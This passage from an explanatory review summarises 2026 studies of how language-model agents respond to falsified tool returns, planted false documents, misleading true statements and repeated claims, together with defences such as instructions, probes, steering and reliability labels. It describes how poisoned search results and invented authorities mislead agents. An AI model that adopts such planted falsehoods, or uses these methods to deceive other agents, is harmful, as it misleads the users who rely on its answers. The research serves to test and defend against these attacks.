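Larger models generally relied more on memory, and 17 of the 31 models relied on it more for countries that people write about often. Qwen3-32B, the largest, showed no such pattern. The wording of the question had a larger effect than either factor. Replacing a question-and-answer format with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context isn't a stable property of a model. An agent's prompt contains many incidental wording choices of this kind.

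Yang and colleagues found that models almost always rejected wrong sums pasted into the prompt. This result doesn't fit any of the three situations, because nothing else in the prompt competed with the sums. A model can work out a sum for itself, so any such scheme should probably include whether the model has some way to check a claim.

### Fourteen models and three faulty tools

In their September 2026 study, Yang and colleagues had models call the tools themselves and gave them false returns ranging from plausible to absurd. The 14 models were Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B, each with and without a reasoning mode; Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite; Gemma-4-12B and 31B; GPT-5.4-mini and nano; GPT-OSS-20B and 120B; DeepSeek-V4-Flash; and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

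The researchers planted two cruder kinds of answer in the search results, besides the plausible ones described earlier. One was the correct answer to a different question, so the results might give "11" as the German chancellor. The other was an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an impossible number, such as the year 54543 instead of 1971.

The sub-agent task was to summarize three documents from a set of 45. In the false summaries, a false claim either replaced a headline claim or was added to an otherwise correct summary. In one summary with a replaced claim, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, is said to describe a system built on convolution instead of attention.

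With the code executor, the models solved 300 arithmetic problems, and software changed every number in the program's output:

number returned = ± correct number × r, or ± correct number ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

In the milder version p lay between 1 and 100, so the result was off by at most a factor of two. In the harsher one p lay between 101 and 10,000, which makes the factor as large as 101. Half of the results in each version also had the wrong sign. The means across the 14 models were:

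| Tool | What was wrong with the return | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | Invented name or impossible number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | Headline claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
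| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

More absurd returns were generally less persuasive. In search, however, the models adopted invented answers almost three times as often as real answers borrowed from elsewhere, probably because an invented answer can still be the right type. For example, the invented name "Teslan Fengrave" is a more plausible answer to a question about a chancellor than the borrowed answer "11".

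No model resisted false tool returns in every setting. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the milder arithmetic errors but 67.7% of the plausible false search answers. Adoption of those search answers ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

Larger models did better, but not reliably. Gemma-4-31B adopted 22.5% of the replaced claims in summaries and Gemma-4-12B adopted 61.4%, but the two were almost level on arithmetic. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse on arithmetic than GPT-OSS-20B. Reasoning made a clearer difference. Reasoning mode cut Qwen3-30B's adoption of plausible search answers from 81.9% to 63.1% and its override rate from 75.2% to 38.5%. The larger Qwen3's adoption rate fell by about as much, and its override rate by somewhat less. On summaries, however, reasoning slightly raised the override rate for both Qwen3 sizes.

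### What the override rate adds

A high adoption rate may consist largely of questions the model couldn't have answered anyway, which the override rate leaves out. The two rates together also allow a rough estimate of what happens on those questions, since

adoption rate = k × override rate + (1 − k) × adoption rate on unknown questions

where k is the share of questions the model knows. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 69.5% correctly without search. If k is about 0.695, and the planted claim arrived equally often for known and unknown questions, its adoption rate was about 86% on the questions it didn't know and 21% on those it did. For GPT-5.4-nano the same arithmetic gives about 90% and 76%. Both models accepted nearly anything plausible when they had no answer of their own. They differed in what they did when they had one, which the plain adoption rates (41.1% and 83.4%) don't reveal.

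A model can reason well and still give up a correct answer. Suppose it gives its own answer a probability of 95% and gives 2% to an alternative, which it then finds on a reputable page. If such a page would state the alternative 90% of the time when it is true and 1% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 90. This raises the odds on the alternative from 2:95 to 180:95, or nearly two to one. But if the odds on the alternative start at 1 to 10,000, the same page leaves them below 1 to 100, and the model should keep its answer. The override rate doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

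Facts that change are the best reason for deference. A model that remembers last year's champion should give way to a search result that names another one, and a model that remembers the first animal in orbit shouldn't. Yang and colleagues divided their questions by how quickly the answer changes, using labels from FreshQA, the question set they drew on:

| How fast the answer changes | Adoption rate | Override rate |
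|---|---|---|
| Never | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Fast | 76.6% | 56.1% |

The adoption rate is higher for facts that change faster, probably because models know fewer of those answers. The override rate barely changes. If models gave up correct answers because those answers might be out of date, the override rate would be far lower for facts that can't change. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered Albert II after reading the altered results.

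The models behind this average differ widely. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite overrode 20.8% of the unchanging answers it knew and 48.1% of the fast-changing ones, which is the sensible direction. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite, overriding 80.6% of the unchanging answers and 50.0% of the fast-changing ones. However, the fast-changing questions that a model answers correctly from memory are an unusual group, because their answers must not have changed since the model was trained.

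In the summary task, the override rate was highest for papers published after the models' training ended (49.4%, against 18.8% for older papers). The models can't have remembered anything about the newer papers, so their correct answers without the tool were presumably guesses from the title. A model should abandon such a guess when a sub-agent that has read the paper contradicts it.

### When a wrong sum looks wrong

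Arithmetic answers don't change over time, and GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems without a tool. It still gave the code executor's wrong number on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. Some of this deference is understandable, because the model was told to use the tool and code executors are usually reliable.

The details suggest that models check a result when checking it is very easy. The 14 models together adopted 56.3% of the mildly wrong numbers with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. The adoption rate was 13.0% for addition and 57.1% for logarithms. A power of a positive number can't be negative, but half of the planted powers were. Seven models adopted between 48% and 50% of the wrong powers, as they would if they accepted every positive result and rejected every negative one. A logarithm can be negative, so its sign alone doesn't reveal an error, and GPT-OSS-120B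 adopted all of the wrong logarithms.

None of the models seems to have routinely used the easiest test, which was to run a program that prints the number 1. The software multiplied every number in the output by the same factor throughout a problem, so this test would have exposed the fault and shown the factor to divide by.

### Longer tasks and larger models

Real tasks have more steps, which could give an agent more chances to notice or make a mistake. Yang and colleagues tested three of the models on 60 questions that require two to four linked facts, and false search results overrode 47.3% of the answers the models knew. On 871 arithmetic word problems, seven models had a mean override rate of 21.4%, lower than in the plain arithmetic test, even though the wrong results always had the right sign.

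In 54 tasks that combined tools, six models had to look up a literary fact, convert it to a number with a table, and do a calculation. With correct returns, the models got more than 98% right. With both tools corrupted, accuracy fell to 26.2% when a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% when search did. Both figures are close to what one would expect if the two errors were independent, so the second tool did not protect the models against the first tool's errors. In the search version, the models adopted 62.6% of the false facts and 52.7% of the false calculations. If those errors were independent, 0.374 × 0.473, or about 18%, of the answers would be free of both.

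In the 90-question search test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) had override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. These rates were below the 56.4% average of the 14 models but above Gemini 3.7 Flash's 21.3%. The samples are too small to rank the four. Claude Sonnet 5's rate, for example, has a 95% interval from 13.6% to 54.5%. This test also counted an answer as known after a single correct attempt without tools, so lucky guesses are more common among its "known" answers than in the main experiment.

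### Asking the model to be careful

The cheapest remedy is an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues wrote three and tried them on six of the models (GPT-5.4-mini and nano, GPT-OSS-20B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-31B, and Qwen3-30B without its reasoning mode). "Compare" tells the model to compare the central claim with its own knowledge before answering. "Verify" tells it to make one different follow-up check if a return conflicts with what it knows. "Disclose" tells it to report conflicting claims to the user and explain its choice. The table gives the models' accuracy when the returns were correct, and their adoption rate when the returns were plausible but false:

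| Tool | Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search | Adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | Accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent | Adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor | Accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor | Adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

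"Compare" lowers adoption most for search and summaries, but it also lowers accuracy when the tool is right. For search, almost all of this loss comes from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models hardly changed. The planted claim also reached Qwen3-30B on only 204 of the 418 questions under this instruction, compared with 381 under "verify". The advice to consult its own knowledge may have led the model to skip searches.

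Such shifts in what reaches the agent also make the gains look larger than they are. "Compare" reduced adoption in search by 5.3 points rather than 7.8 on the questions where the false claim reached the agent both with and without the instruction. "Verify" reduced it by 4.0 points, about as much as a label marking the results as unreliable. Yang and colleagues recommend "verify" as the better balance, and the table supports this, but its effect is uneven. It lowered GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong arithmetic by 29 points but had no effect on that model's adoption of false claims in search.

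The search experiment is also a harsh test of the "verify" instruction, because a follow-up search could only return the same falsehood. The instruction might work better on the open web, where a second search can find a correction.

### Training the model to resist

Yang and colleagues also tested whether further training could teach the skill. They trained Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples; preference training (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two responses; and reinforcement learning (GRPO), in which it earns a reward for correct answers. They then retested the models on search.

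Ordinary fine-tuning on successful runs with correct returns lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 11 points and raised its adoption rate by 12 points. Adding examples in which a model resisted a false return didn't reliably help. Preference training lowered adoption in all three models, but the drop was distinguishable from chance only for Qwen3-30B, where adoption fell by 4.7 points and accuracy by 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning kept accuracy about the same and had no clear effect on adoption. In a further test, training Gemma-4-12B on a teacher model's probabilities lowered its accuracy with correct returns from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0% and slightly raised its adoption rate.

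These were small training runs. The fine-tuning used at most 258 examples, the preference training used 327 pairs of responses, and the reinforcement learning used 452 questions. Qwen3-30B generated all the fine-tuning examples, which may be why they suited GPT-OSS-20B so badly. A developer with far more data might do better, and Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scales they tested.

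There is also a limit that more data wouldn't remove. If a false result looks just like a true one and every other result agrees with it, the model's memory is the only evidence against it. Training a model to trust its memory in that situation will also make it reject true results about facts that have changed. Teaching it to tell good sources from bad would be better, but that requires training material in which the sources differ. Only a quarter of the false examples in the reinforcement learning were of this kind, with one wrong result among four correct ones.

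### What the model's internal state reveals

The models may be able to tell a false return from a true one but fail to act on the difference. Yang and colleagues looked for this difference by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They took the activations just after the first return from the code executor, before the model wrote anything more. They compared runs in which the model accepted a correct return with runs in which it accepted a false one.

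The probes separated false cases from correct ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen false case above a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each probe was tested only on problems that weren't in its training data, so it can't have memorized the answers.

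A probe shows only that the activations contain something that differs between the groups, which need not mean that the models knew the numbers were wrong. The sum of two numbers with three decimals has at most three decimals, while the altered sum may have many more, and a probe could pick that up. The groups also contain different problems. The correct returns cover the six operations about evenly, while the accepted false ones include many more logarithms than additions, because models accept wrong logarithms more often. This difference can't explain a near-perfect score by itself, but it could contribute to one.

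A better test is activation steering, which means changing the activations to see whether the answers change. Yang and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations after false and after correct returns, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model worked on 100 new problems. If the difference signals that a return is false, adding more of it should make the model less likely to accept what the tool returns.

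In Qwen3-30B, applying the intervention at a strength of 0.25 reduced adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy on the same problems from 23% to 29%, while accuracy with correct returns stayed at 100%. Subtracting the same amount raised adoption to 86%. At full strength, adoption fell to 3%, but the model could hardly do arithmetic and got only 10% of problems right even when the tool was correct.

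In the other two models, steering toward the possible alarm signal didn't improve accuracy with false returns. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption fell from 46% to 31% as the strength rose to 1, but its accuracy with false returns stayed near 28%. The share of runs without a usable answer rose from 23% to 41%, which accounts for the entire drop in adoption. For Gemma-4-31B, a strength of 0.25 cut accuracy with false returns from 17% to 7%, and steering the opposite way at twice that strength raised it to 36%.

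A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and use the probe as an external warning system. That would require a probe that works on falsehoods unlike those in its training data, and these probes were trained only on altered numbers from a code executor. A model can compare a wrong sum with its own rough calculation, but it has no such calculation to compare with a page that names the wrong museum director.

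## What makes a false or misleading source persuasive

When a model cannot check a claim against what it knows, it has to rely, as people do, on indirect signs such as who published the page, what kind of document it is, and whether other pages agree. Signs that are harder to fake are better evidence. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, a respected publisher raises the likelihood ratio because it prints fewer false claims than others do. An invented publisher has no such record, even if its name sounds respectable.

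In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested several of these signs with MisKnow-Agent, the method that produced the 5,933 false documents described earlier. They ran 100 research tasks on two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro), and repeated some tests on Gemini Deep Research. One false document raised the mean adoption rate across the six combinations of open-source system and model from 0% to 54.7%.

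The models could recognise these documents as misleading. All three were among the five models that had checked the collection, so each built reports on documents it had rejected when asked, one document at a time, whether the central claim was real. In a research task, the agent has to ask that question itself, and it has less reason to when a document looks like a good source.

### Authority and format

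The standard test used three false documents, written in the style of academic papers and attributed to high-authority institutions. Zhu and colleagues then varied the institution or the style and kept everything else the same. These are the adoption rates:

| What varied | Version | Open systems (mean of six) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | High authority | 61.0% | 54% |
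| Institution | Medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Institution | Low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Style | Paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Style | Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| Style | News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Style | Social post | 37.5% | 28% |

The authority of these invented institutions came only from their names and descriptions. In a pilot run, one model listed a "Pan-Asian Economic Review" as high-authority and a "Daily Wealth Watch Blog" as low-authority. An agent that looked up such an institution would presumably have found nothing, which is a reason to doubt the source.

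Each figure for the open systems is based on 600 reports, so the 3.3-point gap between high and medium authority could be due to chance. In two of the WebThinker combinations, medium-authority institutions did slightly better than high-authority ones. The drop for low authority is more reliable because it appeared in all six combinations.

Style had a larger effect. Papers were the most persuasive and posts the least in every combination, with a mean gap of 23.5 points. Blogs beat news articles in five of the six combinations and in Gemini, which is odd because an agent that ranked formats by reliability would probably put news articles above blogs. Differences in detail may explain this, since papers and technical blogs set out methods and figures, while news articles summarise and social posts have room for very little. If so, part of the style effect comes from how much evidence a document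 appears to contain.

Each test varied one sign of credibility and kept the other at its strongest setting. The posts came from high-authority institutions, and the low-authority documents looked like papers. An anonymous post has neither advantage, so it may well be less persuasive than either type of document.

In one test, *DRNOISE* presented the same false claim to GPT-5.4 as an anonymous forum post, a trade-publication review (the standard version) or an official audit report. Of the 81 tasks the model had solved in the clean condition, it switched to the false answer on 44 with the forum post (54.3%), 68 with the trade review (84.0%) and 67 with the audit report (82.7%). The forum post was also hedged, and a hedged claim deserves less belief wherever it appears, so the test doesn't show how much of the 30-point drop was due to the source.

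The audit report may be slightly more persuasive than its total suggests, because it reached GPT-5.4 in only 94 of the 100 runs, compared with 100 for the trade review. If all six misses fell among the 81 tasks, the audit report succeeded in 67 of 75 cases, or 89%. Even then, its advantage over the trade review is small, although an official audit should count for far more than a trade magazine write-up. In both studies, a source loses some influence if it looks weak but gains little from looking impressive rather than ordinary.

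Low-authority institutions succeeded in only 8% of Gemini's reports, which is unusually low. This shows that a commercial research system can heavily discount weak sources, though outsiders can't tell whether the model, its instructions or some filter is responsible. It offers little protection against anyone who picks a more authoritative name, because medium-authority institutions, which were also invented, still succeeded in 46% of reports.

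### Rank in the search results

Zhu and colleagues found that the position of false documents in an agent's search results made little difference to how often it adopted the false content. The mean adoption rate was 66.2% when the false documents were at the front, 65.5% when they were spread throughout, and 64.5% when they were at the back. The rate varied by no more than 6 points across these placements for any combination of system and model. Rank matters a great deal for people, because few of them read to the bottom of a results page.

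These agents received ten results per search, so the model got the tenth-ranked document as well as the first. Rank decides which pages make the list, but within the list it mattered far less than the stage of the research at which the document arrived, and less than the choice of research system. In the standard test, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 67.0% of reports and WebThinker in 55.0%. The gap was 21 points with Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models on a general capability index, and 5 points with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the strongest.

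### Plausible claims and supporting detail

A false claim on its own rarely persuades a current model. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rate false news claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without fabricated supporting evidence. GPT-5 rated the subtlest claims 1.94 on average without evidence and 3.91 with polished fabricated evidence. Cruder evidence from an earlier method lowered its rating slightly, to 1.72. Across the seven models, the polished evidence raised belief scores by an average of 93.0%.

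Subject matter also affected the ratings. With the polished evidence, GPT-5 rated the subtlest health claims at 3.21 and the subtlest sports claims at 4.08, though it had believed the sports claims a little more to begin with.

The higher ratings are not necessarily errors. Human experts gave the evidence a mean credibility score of 3.79 out of 5 and judged 89.5% of it credible. A careful reader who, like the models, had only the prompt to go on would also have given higher ratings. The result is more worrying for an agent that could look for confirmation but doesn't.

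As a countermeasure, Wan and colleagues had a second model consider what the evidence might be intended to make the reader believe and pass on a warning. They report that this consistently reduced the shift in belief. The method is less useful in practice the more often it also warns against honest evidence, since honest authors want to persuade their readers too.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how believable a claim was, using 540 claims about invented things, graded from highly plausible to impossible. They built small networks of agents that exchange messages, keep private memories and search a shared artificial web. In the main setting, one agent promotes a false claim to five others for ten rounds by sending messages and publishing articles. The acceptance rate is the share of those five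 that accept the claim in the last round.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, four Qwen3 models shown supporting messages or web pages accepted the most plausible claims 97.8% of the time and the impossible ones 82.4% of the time. Without that material, the rates were 2.4% and 0.0%. Implausibility therefore made the models less likely to accept a claim, as it should, but only weakly. By Bayes' rule, a nearly impossible claim should need far more support than a likely one, yet the models usually accepted both with much the same support.

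The Qwen3 models accepted mathematical claims least often (72.4%) and commercial claims most often (98.1%). New products appear all the time, so an unfamiliar one is unremarkable, whereas a model has more to check a mathematical claim against. Acceptance also varied greatly between models. Averaged over three ways of connecting the agents, it was 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5, 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. None of the background pages in this artificial web mentioned the invented things, so a sceptical agent could not find a refutation and could only notice the lack of independent support.

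### Does repetition help?

If an agent reads five false documents instead of one, it might become more convinced, or it might suspect that they share a source. In the open systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, neither happened to any great extent:

| False documents available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean adoption rate | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

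If each document had an independent 54.7% chance of persuading the agent, two documents would succeed 79.5% of the time (1 − 0.453²) and three 90.7%. The actual rates are far lower, so success must depend mostly on the task and the system. On some tasks one document is enough, while on others the agent never sees the claim or dismisses it, no matter how many documents support it.

The documents carried the names of different institutions, so an agent that took them at face value should have treated them as independent confirmations and, by Bayes' rule, given a second one a lot of weight. The flat response therefore doesn't show that the agents sensibly ignored copies.

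Gemini Deep Research behaved differently. Its adoption rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then stayed between 50% and 56% with four or five. It may need corroboration before it accepts a claim, or it may overlook a single file among the many pages its own web search finds. Its rate with one document was also half that of the open systems, which left more room for it to rise.

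Adding advocates had a small effect in the simulated networks. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of agents promoting the claim from one to five, with five other agents to convince, acceptance rose from 84.4% to 88.5%. With the network fixed at ten agents in total, the same increase raised acceptance from 83.4% to 89.4%. These runs apparently used Qwen3-8B, which one advocate nearly always convinced, so acceptance had little room to rise. Each extra advocate also sent messages every round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of documents.

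None of these tests separates copies from independent evidence. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, attempted this with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes/no questions and 15,058 paragraphs from the web that support one side or the other. The paragraphs went straight into the prompt without their web addresses or dates, so this is not an agent test and the models could judge only the text. For a random sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave each model more and more text against its initial answer, either as different paragraphs or as rewordings of a single one. The table gives the share of cases in which the model changed its answer and, for those cases, the average number of texts it took:

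| Model | Changed by different paragraphs | Texts needed | Changed by rewordings | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 (small version) | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as consensus, much as people do in the illusory truth effect, where a statement seems truer the more often they hear it. The higher rates for rewordings are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because rewordings may have had more chances to succeed. The test allowed up to ten texts, but GroupQA has fewer than five paragraphs on each side of an average question, while a model can reword a paragraph any number of times. Consistent with this explanation, rewordings needed more texts to work. For Llama-3.1-70B, different paragraphs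 were more effective than rewordings when there were only one or two texts.

The same column contains better evidence that repetition itself sways models. A rewording adds no information, so a model that ignored rewordings would change its answer after the first text or not at all, and the average would be exactly 1. The averages between 1.67 and 2.24 mean that models often changed their answer only after the second or a later copy. Some of those changes may be due to wording rather than repetition, since each added text gives an unstable answer another chance to flip.

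When the prompt began with one paragraph on each side, the models changed their answers much less often and needed more text to do so. The effect of reworded paragraphs also faded sooner than that of different paragraphs, though only Llama-3.1-70B showed this consistently. Naphade therefore suggests removing duplicates before the model reads the results and deliberately retrieving pages that disagree with each other. Removing duplicates is easy for exact copies but much harder for articles that repeat one claim in different words.

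Llama-3.1-70B could not reliably identify which source most influenced its answers. Naphade asked the model which document would matter most if it were removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would be right around 11% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not well enough for an auditor to rely on it.

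### True statements that mislead

A page can be accurate but answer a different question, such as when a user asks for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015 and the page gives the figure for 2016. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of text with false statements. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions had a true statement about a different date, place or namesake, and a false statement that gave the same wrong answer about the one in the question. Each statement made a single claim, and the true one said explicitly which date, place or namesake it described.

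The experiment covered six open models from four families: Qwen3 in three sizes, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. On questions that a model had answered correctly without any text, the true statement led it to the wrong answer in 29.26% of cases on average, and the false statement did so in 75.38%. OLMo-2-13B raised the first average because true statements misled it 72.79% of the time, compared with an average of 20.55% for the other five models.

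As with override rates, some of the answers that a model "knew" must have been lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options on a sample of 200 questions and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three orders. The rates fell to about 18% for true statements and 58% for false ones, so guessing explains some of the effect but not most of it.

The models often failed to notice the mismatch. When asked separately whether the true statement applied to the question, they correctly said that it didn't in only 62.42% of cases. They chose the wrong answer less often when they had correctly judged the statement inapplicable, but still did so on 20.34% of those questions, compared with 66.06% of the questions where they had judged it applicable. The judgement and the answer came from separate requests, so a model may have noticed the mismatch when asked about it but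 missed it while answering.

When a statement of the correct answer was added, the error rate fell to 0.91% with true statements but was still 21.01% with false ones. This makes sense, because two true statements are compatible and the model only has to pick the one that fits the question. A false statement contradicts the correct one, and models chose the false answer in 38.10% of cases when it came first but in 3.91% when it came second.

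Order may matter most when the opposing texts are short and equally direct. This could explain why the first statement had an advantage in Wang and colleagues' study while search rank had a negligible effect in Zhu and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues set two single-sentence claims against each other, whereas Zhu and colleagues moved false documents around in a list that often contained nothing to contradict them. Naphade presented one paragraph on each side of a question and found that Llama-3.1-70B was only 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting paragraph came first. In the *MISLEADQA* prompts, the first statement was also nearest to the question, which may explain part of its advantage.

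Wang and colleagues instructed models to use only statements that applied to the question, ignore outside knowledge, and abstain if the applicable text was missing or contradictory. When the models saw only the true but inapplicable statement, the instruction reduced the rate of planted wrong answers from 29.26% to 15.06%. Correct answers also fell, from 56.84% to 6.99%, because the models declined to answer 77.85% of the time. The models were doing what the instruction asked, but a user whose model knew the answer would have been better off without it. When the models saw only the correct statement, the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.68% to 91.26%.

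Each misleading text in these questions is a single sentence, whereas the misleading element in the rumour study by Hu and colleagues is a connection between several true posts. Its 14 models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families, read feeds about 1,090 rumours from six news events and judged whether each feed supported the rumour. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Mean acceptance was 74.4% for the proprietary models and 70.3% for the open ones. A further model that reviewed the feed along with five earlier reports still accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. These rates measure acceptance of unsupported claims, some of which could be true. The models were also asked about a specific rumour, which is easier to agree with than to volunteer.

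Hu and colleagues then tested which posts persuaded the models by removing one post from each of 223 misleading feeds. Removing the post that most increased a model's belief when the model read it alone reversed a verdict of "true" in 15.5% of feeds on average, compared with 4.8% for removing a random post. Adding the same post to ordinary reports of the event had no consistent effect on belief, so a post's persuasiveness can depend on the rest of the feed.

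Asking models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem, and it increased acceptance in the two small models for which the study gives results, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B. A model that reasons this way can fill in the missing connection itself instead of questioning it.

Checking the connection between the posts and the claim worked better. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that flags a feed if it strongly promotes a claim but contains no single post that would establish it. The monitor flagged 144 of 158 misleading feeds and 7 of 158 ordinary ones, and passing its assessment to four models improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. However, a true claim may also lack such a post. When the researchers arranged posts around 80 claims that were not rumours, only 38.8% of the feeds contained direct support. The monitor would also reject the correct supplier in *DRNOISE*,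 which no single document identifies.

### Labels that say how reliable a source is

If models are poor judges of sources, a search engine or tool provider could rate the sources for them and attach the ratings to the results. Yang and colleagues added details about the source and its reliability to the results, which modestly reduced adoption of false or misleading content. A plain "Low" or "High" label worked somewhat better than the fuller details. The "Low" label reduced adoption in every model tested, but in search it helped only about as much as the instruction to verify.

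The effect was small partly because, in this setting, a model that took the label into account had no better source to use. On the open web, labeling one page "Low" and a competing page "High" might have a larger effect, because the model could then choose between them.

Yu and colleagues marked every original background page in their simulated networks as official, but acceptance of the false claims fell only from 84.4% to 83.4%. Those pages didn't mention the invented things the claims described, so the label added authority to pages that didn't contradict the claims. For the label to help, an agent would have to reason that official sources would have mentioned such a thing if it existed.

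Reliability labels also need to come from someone other than the publisher, because the publisher of a false page can give itself an impressive institutional name. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, replacing a low-authority name with a high-authority one raised adoption by 14.8 points, nearly three times the reduction from the verify instruction in Yang and colleagues' search test. The systems and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a publisher's description of itself may be more persuasive than a provider's warning.

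## How agents search, check and stop when sources conflict

An agent can tell only a little from a source's appearance about whether its claims are true. It can learn more by searching again, opening the underlying records and comparing them. *DRNOISE*, from July 2026, tests whether agents do this when they can access the records and one document contradicts those records.

### One review against the records

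In the supplier task described earlier, the agent must find which firm had a current safety certificate and three punctual March shipments. The records point to Brindle Components, but the planted review names Orison Fabrication. One chain of records starts with a purchasing directory that lists Brindle as V-73 and Orison as V-18, followed by documents that give certificate expiry dates, the owner of each shipment, and scheduled and actual arrival times. The other chain starts with a table of payment accounts, which lists Brindle as AC-204, and continues through payment, certificate and gate records. The review, from a publication called ProcurementPulse, gives no expiry date or arrival time to support its claim.

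An agent could reject the review without working out the right answer. One late Orison shipment or a lapsed certificate would be enough. Showing that Brindle is the right answer takes more work, because the agent also has to rule out the other suppliers and check that it hasn't missed a fourth shipment.

The researchers ran five models through all 100 tasks three times in each condition, with these mean results:

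| Model | Correct when clean | Correct when corrupted | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Adding one document to the collection lowered the accuracy of each of the four capable models by at least 66 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was already low. Accuracy in the clean condition doesn't predict resistance very well, since MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate there but differed by 16 points in deference. The particular agent software doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell from 70% to 22% in a different research framework, MiroFlow, though this was a single run with a different budget.

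The kind of question made some difference. In one run per model, none of the four capable models solved any corrupted task that involved looking up a code name, selecting a set of lots or adding up costs. On corrupted tasks that asked for a top three in order, Gemini got seven out of ten right and GPT-5.4 got five, while the other two got none. Perhaps computing a ranking gives an agent figures to compare with the false summary, but this is only a guess because there were just ten tasks of each kind.

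### The false answer shortens the search

GPT-5.4 could take up to 100 steps per task. In its fixed run, it averaged 7.1 searches in the clean condition and 4.5 in the corrupted one. The number of runs that retrieved every document in at least one chain fell from 45 to 16 out of 100. All 100 corrupted runs retrieved some truthful records alongside the false summary, so the agent nearly always had something to compare it with. But of the 68 runs in which GPT-5.4 switched from a correct answer to the planted one, only ten had retrieved a complete chain.

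The two collections differ by one document, so that document very probably shortened the searches. It is less certain that the shorter searches caused the wrong answers, because the model can succeed without retrieving a complete chain. GPT-5.4 solved 81 clean tasks but retrieved a complete chain in only 45 runs, so in at least 36 tasks it must have pieced the answer together from parts of the chains or guessed correctly.

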